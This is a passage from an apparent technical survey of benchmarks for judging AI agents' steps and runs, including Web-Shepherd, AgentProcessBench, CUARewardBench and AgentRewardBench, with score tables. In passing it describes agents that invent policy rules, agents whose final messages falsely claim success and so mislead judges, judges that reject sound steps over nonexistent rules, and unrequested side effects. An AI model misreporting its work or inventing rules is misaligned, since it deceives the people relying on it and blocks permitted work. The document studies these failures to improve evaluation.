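| Web-Shepherd-8B (PRM) | yes | 84.0 | 95.7 |

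Web-Shepherd-8B ranked the right action first at every step in 134 of the 220 tasks, while GPT-4o, with the same checklists, did so in 22. On WebArena, Web-Shepherd's trajectory accuracy was 85 per cent with a checklist, and GPT-4o-mini's was 15 per cent with one and 5 per cent without. Kim and colleagues highlight the contrast between 85 and 5 per cent, which overstates the gap because only Web-Shepherd had a checklist in that comparison. The WebArena part has only 20 tasks, so the three percentages represent 17, 3 and 1 tasks.

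The prompted judges depend heavily on the reference checklists. When GPT-4o had to write its own, its step accuracy on Mind2Web fell from 50.5 to 36.5 per cent, while Web-Shepherd-8B's fell from 84.0 to 77.4. An agent working on a new task has no reference checklist, so the lower figures better reflect practical use. Adding screenshots to the page text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Mind2Web from 50.5 to 43.8 per cent, even with the reference checklist.

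Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini scored well below chance. This is probably partly because it was one of the three models that supplied the benchmark's wrong actions, and a model that has just proposed a wrong action is likely to rate it highly. Tied scores may also have contributed, because judges without a checklist gave each action a rating from 1 to 5, averaged over five attempts.

### Web-Shepherd on newer test items

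*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced WebPRMBench, a larger benchmark of the same kind. It has 1,150 steps from four web environments, again with one right and four wrong actions each. It measures pairwise accuracy over the four pairs at each step, and the share of steps at which the right action beats all four others. On the second measure, guessing gives 20 per cent for a judge that scores each action, but only (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent, for one that compares the pairs one at a time.

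Peng and colleagues compared a range of judges on three of the environments. They left out Mind2Web because it resembles the data they and others had used for training.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Right action beats all four |
|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd-8B (PRM) | 59.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted) | 76.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash (prompted) | 81.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet (prompted) | 82.5 | 65.9 |
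| GPT-5 (prompted) | 82.6 | 66.5 |

The ranking has reversed, with Web-Shepherd trailing every prompted judge in the table, including Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. In WorkArena, an office software environment, Web-Shepherd-3B had a pairwise accuracy of exactly 50 per cent.

New websites can't fully explain this. WebArena was new to Web-Shepherd in both benchmarks, but the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the right action first in 95.7 per cent of WebArena steps in WebRewardBench and 43.9 per cent in WebPRMBench. The lack of a reference checklist can't explain it either, because Web-Shepherd still scored 94.2 per cent on the older items when it used its own checklists.

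A more likely cause is the short explanation that accompanies each action in WebRewardBench. The right actions came from people, who left no explanations, so a language model wrote the explanations afterwards. The wrong actions presumably came with explanations from the models that proposed them. Web-Shepherd's training data had the same difference, so the model may have learned to recognise a style of explanation. Peng and colleagues warn that such explanations can reveal the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happened on WebRewardBench, but Web-Shepherd's scores on it are probably too high.

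Web-Shepherd still helps real agents. Kim and colleagues had it choose among five candidate actions at each step of 165 WebArena tasks. With its help, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 57 tasks instead of 39, and one based on GPT-4o completed 65 instead of 52.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge instead, the GPT-4o agent dropped from 52 tasks to 44. That looks like the harm that Li and colleagues found, but it may be noise, since a later run of the same pairing, which Peng and colleagues take from *WebArbiter*, showed a gain of about one point. Either way, GPT-4o-mini was of little use as a judge, although its step accuracy with a checklist was twice the chance level. Without a judge, an agent takes the action it considers best rather than picking at random among its candidates, so a judge helps only if it chooses better than the agent does. A judge can score well above the 20 per cent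 expected by chance on a five-way choice and still choose worse than a strong agent.

Judges of web actions also have to predict what an action will do. Kim and colleagues list faulty predictions among Web-Shepherd's most common errors. In one case, the agent needed to scroll down to reach a save button, but the judge scored scrolling low because the button was not yet visible. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tested giving the judge a separate model's prediction of the page each action would lead to. The judge ranked actions on WebPRMBench better with these predictions than without them when the training data and base model were the same.

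## AgentProcessBench and CUARewardBench: labelling every step of an agent's run

A judge must be able to tell whether an action is good, not just which of two is better, if a developer wants it to find where a finished run went wrong or to reward an agent for the sound part of a failed attempt. AgentProcessBench tests this ability with a human label for every step that a tool-using agent took. CUARewardBench does something similar for agents that operate a desktop computer, with judges working from screenshots. It doesn't label every step, and has only 346 step labels alongside success labels for 272 runs.

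Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench from 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. Five agents, from the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to GPT-5, each attempted 50 tasks from each of four collections:

- HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- GAIA has research questions that require web searches and sometimes local files.
- BFCL has tool-calling tasks that unfold over several requests.
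- τ²-Bench has conversations in which the agent serves a customer and must follow a company's rules.

The agents failed in 528 of the 1,000 runs. An average run has fewer than four steps in HotpotQA and about 14 in τ²-Bench.

### How an error spreads and where it stops

In a hypothetical run, a customer wants to return a pair of headphones and have a lamp sent to a new address. The agent's instructions allow refunds only within 30 days of delivery.

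| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer's orders | The headphones arrived 40 days ago, the lamp has not shipped | +1 |
| 2 | Opens the shop's page on returns | The page is temporarily unavailable | 0 |
| 3 | Tells the customer that returns are possible for 60 days | The customer asks for the refund | −1 |
| 4 | Refunds the headphones | Refund issued | −1 |
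| 5 | Changes the delivery address for the lamp | Address changed | +1 |
| 6 | Notices the 30-day limit, admits the mistake and reverses the refund | Refund reversed | +1 |

Step 1 is correct and useful. Step 2 is neutral because the attempt was sensible and failed for an outside reason. Step 3 is −1 because the agent makes up a rule. Step 4 is a valid tool call that does what the customer asked, but it relies on the invented rule, so the error-propagation rule makes it −1 as well. That rule doesn't apply to step 5, because the lamp has nothing to do with the refund. Step 6 gets +1 for correcting the mistake.

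Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, score research agents against a checklist whose questions depend on each other as little as possible, so an agent that opens the wrong page early can still earn credit later. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) instead uses the same three labels and error-propagation rule as AgentProcessBench. Its researchers compared judges with human labels and chose GPT-5.5 to analyse failures on a large scale.

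The judge's instructions in AgentProcessBench cover several borderline cases. A step that repeats a failed action unchanged usually gets −1 instead of 0. A false statement that nothing later relies on can get a 0. If the agent opens the conversation with a greeting, that message gets +1, so any judge that follows the instructions can easily label it correctly.

### StepAcc and FirstErrAcc

Fan and colleagues use two scores:

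StepAcc = (steps on which the judge's label matches the human label) / (all steps)

FirstErrAcc = (runs in which the judge's first −1 is at the same step as the human one) / (all runs)

A run counts as a match for FirstErrAcc if neither the judge nor the labellers gave any step a −1. FirstErrAcc gives each run the same weight, while StepAcc pools the steps of all runs, so a run with 20 steps counts ten times as much as one with two.

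FirstErrAcc is more lenient than ProcessBench's first-error F1. A judge that never reports an error gets an F1 of 0, but its FirstErrAcc equals the share of flawless runs. Fan and colleagues don't report that share, but the scores of the three Llama judges may hint at it. Their FirstErrAcc is 54 to 60 per cent on HotpotQA, 28 to 31 on GAIA, 24 to 31 on BFCL and 40 to 47 on τ²-Bench. These scores would be likely if the Llama models rarely answered −1 and got most of their credit from flawless runs. If so, a judge might reach a FirstErrAcc of 60 on HotpotQA without any skill at finding errors.

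### What a judge earns by always answering +1

Most of the steps in the benchmark are good, so a judge can earn a respectable StepAcc by approving everything. Fan and colleagues don't give this baseline, but it follows roughly from their statistics. In HotpotQA, 89 failed runs averaged 5.2 steps, of which 25.5 per cent were correct, and 161 successful runs averaged 2.7 steps, of which 82.3 per cent were correct. The share of +1 steps is therefore

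(89 × 5.2 × 0.255 + 161 × 2.7 × 0.823) / (89 × 5.2 + 161 × 2.7) ≈ 53 per cent

This calculation assumes that the published percentages pool the steps of all runs in each group. If they are instead averages of each run's percentage, the true baseline could be somewhat different. The same method gives the other figures in the bottom row of the table.

| Judge | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | StepAcc, all steps | FirstErrAcc, average |
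|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5-Thinking | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 72.3 | 70.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
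| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| Always +1 (calculated) | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 | – |

On BFCL, 17 of the 20 judges fall below the baseline, GPT-5.2 by 5 points and GPT-5.2-Thinking by 12. The exceptions are Kimi-K2.5-Thinking and the two versions of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and the Gemini version without extended reasoning beats the baseline by less than a point. Eight judges fall below the baseline on τ²-Bench, four on GAIA, and only the three Llama models on HotpotQA. Of the four datasets, GAIA is the best test of a judge's skill, because a judge that approves every step scores so low on it. It also separates the judges most clearly, with Gemini 27 points ahead of the best open Qwen model.

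GPT-5.2 is more useful on BFCL than a judge that approves everything, which would never find a mistake. GPT-5.2 handled the first error correctly in 52.8 per cent of BFCL runs. Its low StepAcc means it rejected good steps more often than it caught bad ones. StepAcc weights false alarms and missed errors equally, but a developer who wants to stop an agent before it deletes a file may accept some false alarms.

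All 20 judges were general language models given instructions, so AgentProcessBench did not measure how math-trained PRMs perform on agents' steps. Testing a PRM would also require a way to convert its single score into one of three labels.

The newest models in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026, and scores for later frontier models are hard to find. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* has later results for three small Qwen3 judges. Training them only to predict whether runs succeeded raised their average FirstErrAcc by 2.5 to 5.4 points. Qwen3-8B-Thinking, for example, rose from 41.5 to 46.0. But Fan and colleagues had already measured 46.0 for that model without this training, so differences of four or five points between papers may come from the set-up.

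### Too much approval, and sometimes too little

Fan and colleagues compared the labels of two judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with the human labels in detail. Both judges gave +1 too often. Qwen did so more than Gemini, which was the main reason it was less accurate.

This bias can't be universal, because GPT-5.2-Thinking often erred in the other direction. It scored 12 points lower on BFCL than an always-positive judge, which gets every good step right, so it must have rejected good steps that make up at least 12 per cent of the total. This would fit one of the failures Fan and colleagues describe, in which a judge overthinks a correct step and marks it down for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. They suggest instead that chat models suit multi-turn tasks better, since GPT-5.2-Chat beat the thinking version on both BFCL and τ²-Bench.

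Both judges had more trouble with neutral steps than with good or bad ones, and most often mislabelled them as good (+1). Fan and colleagues explain that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Yet the instructions require the judge to assess each step using only the information available at that point. A search that looks promising but leads nowhere could therefore count as good under the instructions but neutral in hindsight.

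But neutral steps have little effect on the scores. By the same calculation as for the baseline, they make up about 5 per cent of all steps, and 9 or 10 per cent in GAIA. A judge that never answered 0 would lose only about 5 points of StepAcc, whereas confusing good steps with bad ones can lower it much more.

Judges also do worse on long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each collection, StepAcc fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the judge, and FirstErrAcc by 10.8 to 21.7. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because of a badly formed tool call. In τ²-Bench, they tend to come later, when the agent breaks a company rule or misreads a new request.

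### Agents that fail early look better

Step labels can also mislead people comparing agents. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks.

Suppose two agents each take two good steps and then make a mistake. The first stops there, so two thirds of its steps are good. The second takes seven more steps that all depend on the mistake, so only 20 per cent of its steps are good. Both failed at the same point, and the second at least had a chance to recover. The error-propagation rule widens the gap, because without it some of the seven later steps might count as good.

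A judge that picks the run with the highest share of +1 steps would favour the run that ended early, for the same reason. Counting the +1 steps instead would favour long runs.

### Picking one of eight GAIA runs

Fan and colleagues tested whether step labels help to choose among eight attempts at the same GAIA task. A majority vote among the eight answers was right on 49.1 per cent of the tasks, and at least one attempt was right on 77.4 per cent. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks.

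The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each judge picked a right answer. "Outcome only" takes the first attempt that the judge marks as successful. "Outcome, then steps" uses the step labels to choose among all the attempts marked successful. In the last column, the judge rates each step independently, without the error-propagation rule.

| Judge | Outcome only | Share of +1 steps | Outcome, then steps | Outcome, then steps, no propagation |
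|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

Adding the step labels to the outcome judgment helped every judge, by one to eight tasks. This comparison is fairly easy to win, since "outcome only" can't choose among several attempts that look successful and takes the first. Only three of the five judges beat the majority vote, which needs no judge. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking did best, with 34 tasks against 26.

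Error propagation could plausibly help with this. If an agent misreads a page at step 2 and then does eight otherwise correct calculations with the wrong number, a judge that rates each step independently may approve nine of the ten steps. With propagation, it approves only the first, and the run drops to the bottom of the ranking. But the judge then has to trace the consequences of an error correctly, because one false alarm can give a good run a low rank.

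The results fit this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Without the rule, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking lost seven tasks and Gemini lost three, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons less before answering, gained two. Even the loss of seven could be due to chance. If dropping the rule made ten right choices wrong and three wrong choices right, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

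### CUARewardBench and its key actions

An agent that operates a desktop computer clicks, types and scrolls, and usually receives a screenshot in return. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the judge screenshots instead of text. The tasks come from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, VS Code and the image editor GIMP. Seven agents produced the runs, all shorter than 25 steps. Lin and colleagues left out tasks that no agent could do and those that nearly all could.

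People labelled 139 of the 272 runs as successes and 133 as failures. To succeed, a run has to leave the computer in the state that the user asked for, without harmful side effects. A step is correct if it makes success more likely:

P(success after the action) > P(success before it)

An action that lowers the probability is incorrect. This resembles the definition Xi and colleagues proposed for agents, except that people estimate the change using their own judgment instead of restarting the agent many times.

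Lin and colleagues excluded most redundant actions, which leave the probability of success unchanged, because labellers found them hard to identify. They also labelled only key actions, meaning good actions that help a lot but aren't the obvious choice and bad actions that do a lot of harm but look reasonable. The 182 good and 164 bad actions include some bad ones from successful runs and some good ones from failed runs. A judge that always answered "good" would score 52.6 per cent. These choices avoid the trouble with neutral steps, but they also mean the scores don't show how well a judge would label the ordinary clicks that make up most runs.

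### Scores that depend on the prompt

Lin and colleagues tested the judges on steps with two prompts from earlier projects. The OpenCUA prompt covers one action at a time and shows the screen before and after it, along with earlier screenshots, but nothing later. The SE-WSM prompt covers the whole run and requires the judge to identify whether it succeeded, which steps were redundant and where the first error occurred.

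*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists scores for newer judges. In the table, "good" is the percentage of good actions the judge accepted, "bad" is the percentage of bad actions it rejected, and "all" is its accuracy on all 346 actions.

| Judge | OpenCUA: good | OpenCUA: bad | OpenCUA: all | SE-WSM: good | SE-WSM: bad | SE-WSM: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
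| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 67.0 | 43.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.8 | 41.5 | 61.7 | 67.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 89.0 | 44.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.1 | 36.6 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 64.8 | 86.0 | 74.9 |

Overall accuracy has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B is indistinguishable from a judge that always approves, while GPT-5 is clearly better.

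Changing the prompt barely affects GPT-5's overall accuracy but reverses its bias. With the OpenCUA prompt it misses 38 per cent of the bad actions, and with the SE-WSM prompt it rejects 35 per cent of the good ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the OpenCUA prompt's leniency to its narrow view of the run, since an action can look fine until its consequences appear. This explanation fits the stronger judges, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B becomes more lenient when it sees the whole run. A judge's tendency to approve therefore depends partly on the prompt, which may also be true of the bias towards +1 in AgentProcessBench.

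The best of the original judges, GLM-4.5V-106B, scored 82.0 per cent on whole runs, 14 points higher than on individual steps. Some of that gap is deliberate, because the labellers looked for bad actions that seem reasonable.

Shang and colleagues improved the step scores without a stronger model. Their method first divides a finished run into groups of steps with a common subgoal, such as opening a settings page. Qwen3.6-27B then rates each action, taking into account the later actions in its group, and rates each group by what it contributes to the task. The method multiplies the two ratings, which are each between 0 and 1. For example, a well-executed, efficient click might get 0.8 and its half-finished group 0.4. The product is 0.32, which is below the cut-off of 0.4, so the click counts as bad.

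This method scored 81.3 per cent, compared with 67.3 and 70.8 for the same model with the two standard prompts. Accuracy fell to 75.7 when Shang and colleagues put the whole run into a single group, and to 73.7 when they used fixed windows of five screenshots. The way evidence is presented to the judge evidently matters a good deal. The lead of 3.6 points over GPT-5 is too small to mean much with 346 labels, particularly since GPT-5 was tested without the grouping.

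### Answering only when all agree

Lin and colleagues tried to make the verdicts more reliable by combining three set-ups, one with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two with GLM-4.5V-106B under different prompts. The ensemble gives a verdict only if all three agree. It was right 81.7 per cent of the time when it called an action good and 85.1 per cent of the time when it called one bad. The ICML 2026 version of *CUARewardBench* reports 83.1 and 86.2 per cent.

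However, the ensemble often gives no verdict. The original figures imply that it judged only about 156 of the 346 actions and correctly rejected just 40 of the 164 bad ones. That may be acceptable for filtering training data, where a developer can collect more runs, but it is of little use for stopping a live agent before it does harm.

### What the judges overlook on the screen

Lin and colleagues examined 53 wrong verdicts that GLM-4.5V-106B gave on whole runs. Many of the same mistakes would also lead to wrong judgments about single steps.

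| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | The judge sees that the agent set the decimal separator correctly, then argues itself out of it |
| Reading the screen | 16 | The agent strikes through a line except for its last few characters, and the judge doesn't notice |
| Understanding the action | 9 | The agent clicks "OK", but the judge believes that it never confirmed |
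| Knowledge | 8 | The task is to enlarge the text, the agent magnifies the whole screen, and the judge accepts this |
| Missing evidence | 1 | The agent compresses an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot shows the file size |

Lin and colleagues report that marking the position of each click on the screenshot greatly reduces mistakes about actions. A script that reads the file size could fix the last case, but a better model couldn't, because the evidence isn't in the screenshots.

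Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, found that a judge's verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots from the same run, even though the input always included the one image that settled whether the run had succeeded. Adding the same amount of image noise did not have this effect, so the trouble seems to come from similar-looking screens rather than from the length of the input.

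### A label for every click

Wan and colleagues also built CUAStepBench, which fills the gap that CUARewardBench leaves. It has a human label, correct or incorrect, for each of 5,634 steps in 278 runs across 177 applications. About 500 of the steps are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 91 per cent of the time. They therefore report the ordinary F1 on the error steps instead of accuracy. On that measure, approving every step scores 0 and flagging every step scores about 16.

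Their own system, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash, had the highest F1, 45.7. It found 43.0 per cent of the errors, and 48.7 per cent of its flags were correct. The method of Shang and colleagues, using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, found 57.2 per cent of the errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong, so its F1 was 39.9. OS-Themis, an earlier system running on Qwen3-VL-8B, had an F1 of 15.5, no better than flagging everything.

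The runs in CUAStepBench are harder than average, because Wan and colleagues kept those on which their own judge was unsure whether the agent had succeeded. Even so, the contrast with CUARewardBench is large. The method that judged 81 per cent of the key actions correctly on CUARewardBench raises more than two false alarms for every real error when it judges CUAStepBench runs click by click.

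## AgentRewardBench: judging whether a web agent succeeded

AgentRewardBench labels whole runs rather than individual steps, so it tests whether a judge can tell a web agent's successes from its failures, but not whether it can identify the step that went wrong. Developers often use the same models for both tasks, and people can label a run as a success or failure much faster than they can label every step. It would therefore be useful to know how well a judge's accuracy on runs predicts its accuracy on steps.

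AgentRewardBench dates from April 2025 and contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-VL). The agents attempted tasks from five collections: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent must find the newest advert for a white Google Pixel phone and comment with a bid 10 dollars below the seller's price.

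An expert reviewed each run and answered three questions:

- Did the agent complete the task? A comment that offers the wrong price would be a failure.
- Did it cause side effects? An extra comment on a stranger's listing would count, even if the agent also posted the right one.
- Did it repeat itself needlessly, for example by reloading the same page of phones six times?

The benchmark's own prompted judge answers all three questions in a single reply. It receives the page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's structure.

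### Precision and what approving everything earns

Developers use such judges to collect training data. They run an agent on many tasks and train it on the runs that the judge accepts. If the judge rejects a successful run, developers only need to run the agent again. Accepting a failed run is worse, because the agent is then trained on a mistake. The main measure is therefore precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts.

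A judge that always answers "success" has a recall of 100 per cent, and its precision equals the share of runs that succeeded. A judge that answers at random has the same precision on average, so this share is the chance level for precision. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) lists the agents' success rates, as judged by experts, for three of the five collections. They average 29 per cent in VisualWebArena, 38 per cent in WebArena and 15 per cent in WorkArena++, or about 27 per cent over all three.

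No language-model judge exceeded 70 per cent precision in the original tests. GPT-4o came closest, with 69.8 per cent precision and 83.1 per cent recall. Its precision was far above chance, but about three in ten of the runs it judged successful had failed.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, recommend a related measure, the false-pass rate, which is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. If s is the share of successful runs, R the recall and F the false-pass rate, then

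precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

With s at 27 per cent, GPT-4o's scores imply a false-pass rate of about 13 per cent. Out of 1,000 runs, GPT-4o would pass about 224 that succeeded and 97 that failed.

By the same formula, precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If GPT-4o's recall and false-pass rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 90 per cent for an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent for one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Filtering training examples with the judge is therefore least effective for weak agents, which have the greatest need for good examples.

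Precision matters less when a judge supplies rewards for reinforcement learning, because the agent also learns from rejected runs and a judge that rejects a success discourages good behaviour. Wan and colleagues trained two computer-using agents with different judges and tested them on held-out tasks. The agents' average success rate was 29.8 per cent with the team's judge and 24.8 per cent with CUAJudge, an earlier system. On CUAStepBench, the team's 9-billion-parameter judge had much higher recall than CUAJudge but lower precision (68.6 per cent against 72.0 or 78.6, depending on CUAJudge's underlying model). The team's judge also gives graded scores and some credit for good steps, so recall may not explain the whole difference in success rate.

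### Stricter judges

Newer judges quickly passed 70 per cent precision. *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced WebJudge, which lists the key requirements of a task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and uses the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. The table shows precision in per cent.

| Judge | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena++ | All five collections |
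|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" (calculated) | 29 | 38 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4o with the accessibility tree | 63.0 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 69.8 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 69.8 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 73.7 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 74.5 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 82.0 |

The second and third rows use the same version of GPT-4o, so the better selection of evidence accounts for about 4 points. Switching to o4-mini, a reasoning model, added another 8 points, but recall was only 47.8 per cent.

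A judge this strict measures agents' success rates poorly. According to the experts, the Claude agent completed 55.1 per cent of its WebArena tasks. The rate was 33.3 per cent under WebJudge with o4-mini and 64.1 per cent under the original GPT-4o judge. WebJudge still ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts, but the GPT-4o judge ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, whose success rate was 9 points higher according to the experts.

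*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges from late 2026 on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench, 92 of them successful. The judges read the goal, the actions, the agent's reasoning and a shortened accessibility tree of the last page, but no screenshots. AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5.

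| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-pass rate (calculated) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" (calculated) | 31.5 | 100.0 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 | 8.5 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 0.933 |
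| Kev-4B | 65.3 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 21.5 | 0.887 |

The four prompted judges reject many good runs and accept few bad ones, while the judges of early 2025 made the opposite mistake. At the 27 per cent success rate used above, Opus 5.5 would accept about 147 successful runs and 22 failed ones out of 1,000. To obtain as many successes as with GPT-4o, a developer would need 50 per cent more runs but would get about a third as many failures.

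It is hard to say how much of this change comes from better models, since the runs and inputs differ from those of 2025. A judge given a shortened page and no images may reject a run simply because the proof of success is missing. The best sign of real progress is that GPT-5.6 with reasoning has 17 points more recall than WebJudge with o4-mini, with precision within a point. The differences among the newest judges are less certain. Opus 5.5 accepted only 56 runs, six of them wrongly, so its true precision could plausibly be between about 79 and 95 per cent.

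The ordinary F1 score ranks these judges misleadingly. Haiku 5.5 scores only 2 points more than a judge that approves everything, even though its AUROC shows that it separates successes from failures well. Kev-4B, a small decision model, which returns a probability for each question without writing any text, has the highest F1 in the table mainly because it accepts so many runs. When Subramanian raised its cut-off until its precision was about that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88.0 to 29.3 per cent. A developer who wants clean training data should therefore compare judges' recall at the same precision.

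### Side effects are hard to spot, repetition is easy

In a 2025 test of different inputs for GPT-4o-mini, only about 7 per cent of the runs it flagged for side effects had any. Subramanian's sample has 19 runs with side effects out of 292, so flagging every run would give a precision of 6.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have had almost no skill at detecting side effects.

The four prompted judges of 2026 reach F1 scores of 27 to 34 on side effects, while flagging everything would score about 12. These scores are still too low to trust the judges to screen an agent that spends money or sends messages. They are also rough, because they rest on 19 positive cases.

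Repetition is far easier to detect, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 for the same judges. These scores could partly reflect how common repetition is, but Kev-4B's AUROC of 0.930 shows that it can distinguish repetitive runs from others. A judge can find repetition by comparing the agent's actions with each other, but to find a side effect it has to recognize actions the user did not ask for, and no instruction lists them all.

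*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) handles side effects separately for this reason. Its judge writes the criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run. Later, it checks the run again for significant unrequested actions, such as buying a warranty along with a product.

### How a judge comes to accept a failure

In one AgentRewardBench run, the agent had to buy a box of cereal. It placed the cereal in the cart but never bought it, and the judge accepted the run as a success. Finding the product and adding it to the cart are correct steps, and nothing in the cart looks wrong, so the judge can only catch the failure by noticing that the task required a purchase and that no order exists.

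False passes like this one are also very harmful in training data. An agent trained on this run would learn to stop at the cart without completing the purchase, and the same judge would presumably keep marking that as a success.

The agent's own account can make a judge more likely to err. If the agent had ended the cereal run by saying it had bought the cereal, a judge that believed this would have had even less reason to look for an order. Quinn and colleagues describe the same pattern in customer service, where an agent checks the customer's identity, explains its plan and politely confirms a booking that had ended in an error.

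*An Illusion of Progress?* compares judges that do and don't read the agent's final message, using a separate set of 300 web tasks. The judge from an earlier project, WebVoyager, reads the final message and all the screenshots but not the list of actions. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with people on 73.9 per cent of runs by five agents. WebJudge, which doesn't read the final message, agreed with people on 82.9 per cent of runs by the same agents. The paper attributes much of the gap to invented claims in the final messages, though the two judges also differ in the other evidence they use.

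A judge can't always ignore the agent's final message, because in some tasks that message contains the answer the user asked for. Rosset and colleagues instead have their judge score the run twice, once with the screenshots and once without, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. Where the two conflict, the judge goes by the screenshots. They report false-pass rates of 1 to 8 per cent on their own test runs, compared with at least 22 per cent for WebJudge and 45 per cent for the WebVoyager judge. Their judge runs on GPT-5.2 and the other two normally use o4-mini and GPT-4o, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

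More evidence can make a judge's verdicts worse. GPT-4o-mini had lower precision on AgentRewardBench with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree than with the screenshot alone. Wan and colleagues similarly found that extra screenshots from the same run made verdicts worse. But too little evidence also causes errors. Runs by OpenAI's Operator often exceed 100 screenshots. A judge that looked only at the last screenshot agreed with people on 71.7 per cent of Operator's runs, while WebJudge agreed on 81.8 per cent.

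### Later tests of whole runs

Plan-RewardBench has judges compare two complete runs of a tool-using agent and pick the better one, so a judge's strictness doesn't matter and random guessing scores 50 per cent. The cases cover complex planning, recovery from errors, requests that an agent should refuse, and tasks for which no suitable tool exists. The worse runs include models' own attempts and altered versions, some with only a minimal edit. Prompted judges and reward models all struggled, whether the reward models output only a score or wrote out a judgment, and accuracy fell sharply on long runs.

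*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends the comparison with human verdicts to phone apps, and *OSReward* (2026) covers several platforms.

Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce false passes by improving the judge's instructions. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, guided by runs with known outcomes, while the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed the same. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the false-pass rate was 17.3 per cent with general instructions and 11.5 per cent with the rewritten ones. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The percentages match 9 and 6 of 52 failed runs, a difference of three runs that could easily be due to chance.

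### What a success label reveals about the steps

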